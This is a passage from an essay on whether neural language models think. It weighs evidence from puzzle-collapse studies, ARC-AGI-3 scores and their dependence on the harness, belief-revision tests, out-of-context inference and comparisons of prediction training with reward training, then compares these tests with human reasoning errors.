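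In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did no better on easy versions than similar models that answered without a long chain of thought. They did better on harder versions, but both kinds of model failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, though they had room to write more. Giving them the method in the prompt did not help much.

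A sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a solver whose skill never changes can produce one. Suppose a solver knows the method but gets each move wrong one time in a thousand, and a single wrong move spoils the solution. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of moves, which is 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. On a graph, the solver would seem to lose the ability at around ten discs.

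Alex Lawsen made two other objections in a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The researchers had asked for every move, and a full list for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, more than the models could write within their limits. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could supply one. Another puzzle, in which people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution in some of its larger versions, so failing those was not a mistake.

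These objections don't remove all of Apple's evidence. A solution for ten discs would have fitted within the limits. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may simply remember the program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about five in the river puzzle, which is the hardest result for the models' defenders to explain. The number of moves can't account for that difference. It might arise because the Tower of Hanoi is more famous, or because planning a crossing is harder than following a regular pattern.

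The scores are out of date. A current model that can run code would also change the test, because it could write and run a program that prints the answer for 20 discs. Testers would then have to decide whether the program counts as part of the solver, as they would with a person using a calculator.

### Problems that were not in the training data

Memorised answers help little with a new kind of problem. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%.

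By September the foundation had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the program that passes information between the game and the model. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. Both scores are high enough to be clear evidence against the critics who expected failure on unfamiliar games.

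The gap between the two figures shows that the score depends on the harness as well as the model. People also do better at long puzzles when they can take notes, and we don't usually say that the notebook did the thinking. But if a harness kept track of the rules that the player had discovered, it would do part of what the test is meant to measure. Developers may also have trained a model on many similar games, in which case the general approach would not be new to it, even if each test game was.

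Unsolved problems in mathematics seem to offer the strictest test, since no training text contains a solution. However, a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a website tracks which are still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, said the model had found solutions in published papers he had not known about. This was useful, but it tested the model's ability to search rather than to prove. AI systems have since solved some problems that had no known solution, and a checked proof of a new result is very unlikely to come from memorised text alone.

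Current leading models have had long training by reward as well as prediction, so their results on games and open problems cannot show what prediction alone produces. Success on new problems is better evidence of what trained networks can do than of what the prediction objective contributed. To isolate the effect of prediction, researchers would have to give the same problems to the base models, and that comparison is difficult.

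### Changing an answer with a reason

Gottlieb and colleagues propose a test based on how a system changes its mind. If a step in thought is an inference, a good reason should be able to change it. They say an association can change only through extinction or counterconditioning. In *extinction*, repeated experience of one thing without the other gradually weakens the link, as when a dog that salivates at a bell hears it many times without getting food. In *counterconditioning*, a reward or penalty changes the link, as when a dog gets a shock each time it tries to leave the yard.

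They then describe ways to change a language model. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always follow "sleep" with "furiously". After further training on Wikipedia, it might produce "peacefully" instead, which they count as extinction. If people give low ratings to the reply "that's a stupid question", the model stops using it, which they count as counterconditioning. Changing the temperature, by contrast, affects all the answers at once, somewhat like an electrode in a brain.

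The remaining case is conversation. Suppose a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user replies that Baltimore isn't in Texas. The reply is a good reason for the model to change its answer, but the model may not change it for that reason, just as a child may eat vegetables only to please her parents and not because they are healthy. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a thinker can act on a reason only by believing it, and that a model can't acquire a belief during a conversation because its weights don't change.

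The example of people with severe amnesia already casts doubt on that claim about belief. The test also can't favour either view. If nothing in a prompt can count as a reason, a model that responds perfectly to every argument gets the same result as one that ignores them all, so the result is equally likely on both views.

A more informative version would allow evidence in the prompt to change the answer, and would compare the effect of relevant evidence with that of irrelevant remarks in similar words. The experiment with Anna's ice cream comes close. GPT-4's accuracy was 90% when Anna recognised what was inside, and 27% when she recognised what was written on the label. The wording of the two stories is almost the same, but only the first gives a reason to think that Anna knows about the ice cream.

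Other results fit this less well. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers by 9/5 and add 32, and it did better if the prompt said that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, which might count as useful information. It also did better if the prompt began by saying that it had to return an answer based on an input, which gave it no information. According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, misleading arguments lower models' accuracy on probability problems, and they do the most harm when they come from another model's wrong answer. Plausible bad arguments mislead people too, so this test should measure whether a good argument has more effect than a bad one in the same style.

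Researchers can also test whether a model can draw conclusions from evidence it saw only in training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, "City 50337". Afterwards, the models could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing any distances in the prompt. The method was unreliable, especially with weaker models and more complicated facts. But when it worked, the models had reached a conclusion that the distances supported and no training example stated, so training had done more than strengthen or weaken particular associations. The further training used next-token prediction, though the models had already been through post-training.

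### The same network with a different objective

Training identical networks on identical data, with only the objective changed, would be the most direct test of what prediction contributes. Researchers could then compare the networks' internal mechanisms and their performance on cases unlike the training data. If the network trained on prediction learned a list of special rules where one trained on another objective learned a general method, critics of prediction would have the evidence they need.

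Small experiments come close to this. In the route-finding task, changing the objective eliminated the shortcut, but so did reversing the route, so the comparison does not show that prediction itself was the cause. In the network that did addition on a clock, the prediction part of the objective stayed the same, and whether the network memorised answers or learned a general method depended on a penalty on large weights.

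*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared training by prediction with training by reward more directly. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Training by reward improved the model's performance under the new rule, while training it to predict worked solutions, token by token, made its performance worse.

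This experiment supports the critics on one point, because the model trained by prediction learned habits that failed when the rule changed. But that model learned from solutions the researchers supplied, while the model trained by reward learned from its own attempts, so the data differed as well as the objective. Both started from the same pre-trained model, so the experiment compares two ways of continuing training after pre-training. Training by reward also worked only after some training on examples had taught the model to answer in the right form. Comparing the two objectives from the start is much harder, because a network with random weights almost never earns a reward on a language task.

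### The tests side by side

In the table, "general methods" means the network has learned something that carries over to new cases, and "associations only" means it relies on resemblance to its training data. Even using a general method is not the same as thinking, since an ordinary program can follow one.

| Test | General methods predict | Associations only predict | Result so far | Main confound |
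|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and unlikely answers | Equal accuracy | Lower accuracy on unlikely answers | Large differences in both GPT-4 and o1-preview | A partly learned rule gives the same pattern |
| Small changes to familiar problems | The answer changes when it should | The familiar answer persists | Many failures in 2023, most of them in GPT-4 repaired by one added sentence | One missing step can look like a missing ability |
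| Rising difficulty | Gradual loss through slips | Failure beyond familiar sizes | Collapse in 2025 models | Small slips also produce a collapse, and some puzzles were too long or impossible |
| Novelty | Some success | Failure | High scores in 2026 | Harnesses, practice on similar tasks and training by reward |
| Response to reasons | Relevant evidence has more effect than similar irrelevant words | Wording matters more than relevance | Mixed | Disagreement about whether a prompt can supply a reason |
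| Controlled training | Prediction teaches methods that transfer | Other objectives transfer better | Mixed, from small or partial comparisons | The data or the starting point often differ too |

### Would people pass?

People are also affected by how likely an answer sounds. In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. The correct answer depended only on logic, just as the correct reading of a coded message depends only on the cipher. Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions, but 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was not.

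Failing a test can't show that a system doesn't think if thinkers fail it too. At most, it shows that the system lacks the ability the test measures. Children under about four clearly think, but they usually fail false-belief tests. An adult solving the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi in their head would probably make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves. A hurried reader might misjudge the story about Mark, which says that neither man knows what happened in the room while he was away.

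This doesn't excuse every error, because the pattern of mistakes is evidence about the process that produced them. A pupil who forgets to carry a 1 gets an answer that is wrong by exactly ten, which suggests the pupil was following the school method. A model that wrongly decodes a message as a fluent sentence about the apocalypse was evidently relying on what people tend to write. A model that changes its answer about what Sam believes because of an extra space is making an error few people would make.

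McCoy and colleagues warn that tests made for people exaggerate how similar models are to us. Most questions have one right answer, so any accurate system will agree with people on them, and test designers look for the mistakes that people tend to make. A test written for human codebreakers, for example, would not check whether they could decode random strings of words. McCoy and colleagues recommend first finding out what a model does well and badly, and only then asking how far it resembles a person. This is sensible, but resembling a person is not the same as thinking, since a mind with a very different history might think well and still make mistakes that no person would make.

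### Definitions that no behavioural test can settle

Under some definitions of thinking, none of these tests can show whether a network thinks. If thinking requires conscious experience, even a perfect score would not settle the question, because there is no agreed way to infer experience from behaviour. The same is true if Searle's argument is right, or if thinking starts from feeling, as Han holds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar problem about reference. They imagine a community whose texts have the same statistics as ours but different meanings. A network trained on those texts would give the same answers as one trained on ours, so its answers could not show what its words refer to, if anything.

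Researchers can partly test Smith's requirement of commitment to the world. They can check whether a system corrects itself when its picture of a situation is wrong, or refuses to accept a convenient falsehood. But they can't tell from this whether the system cares about the truth or has only learned to act as if it does.

On the modest definition, thinking means moving between states that are about something, in ways that depend on what they are about. This is harder to test because it concerns the process behind an answer, and a large enough table of stored answers could pass any finite list of tests without that process. No network could contain a table for every possible conversation, so broad success on new problems makes that explanation very unlikely. But many other processes could produce the same answers, and behaviour is less help in deciding between them. To find out whether a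 model reaches "ice cream" through a state that represents what Anna knows, researchers would have to find that state inside the network, change it, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.
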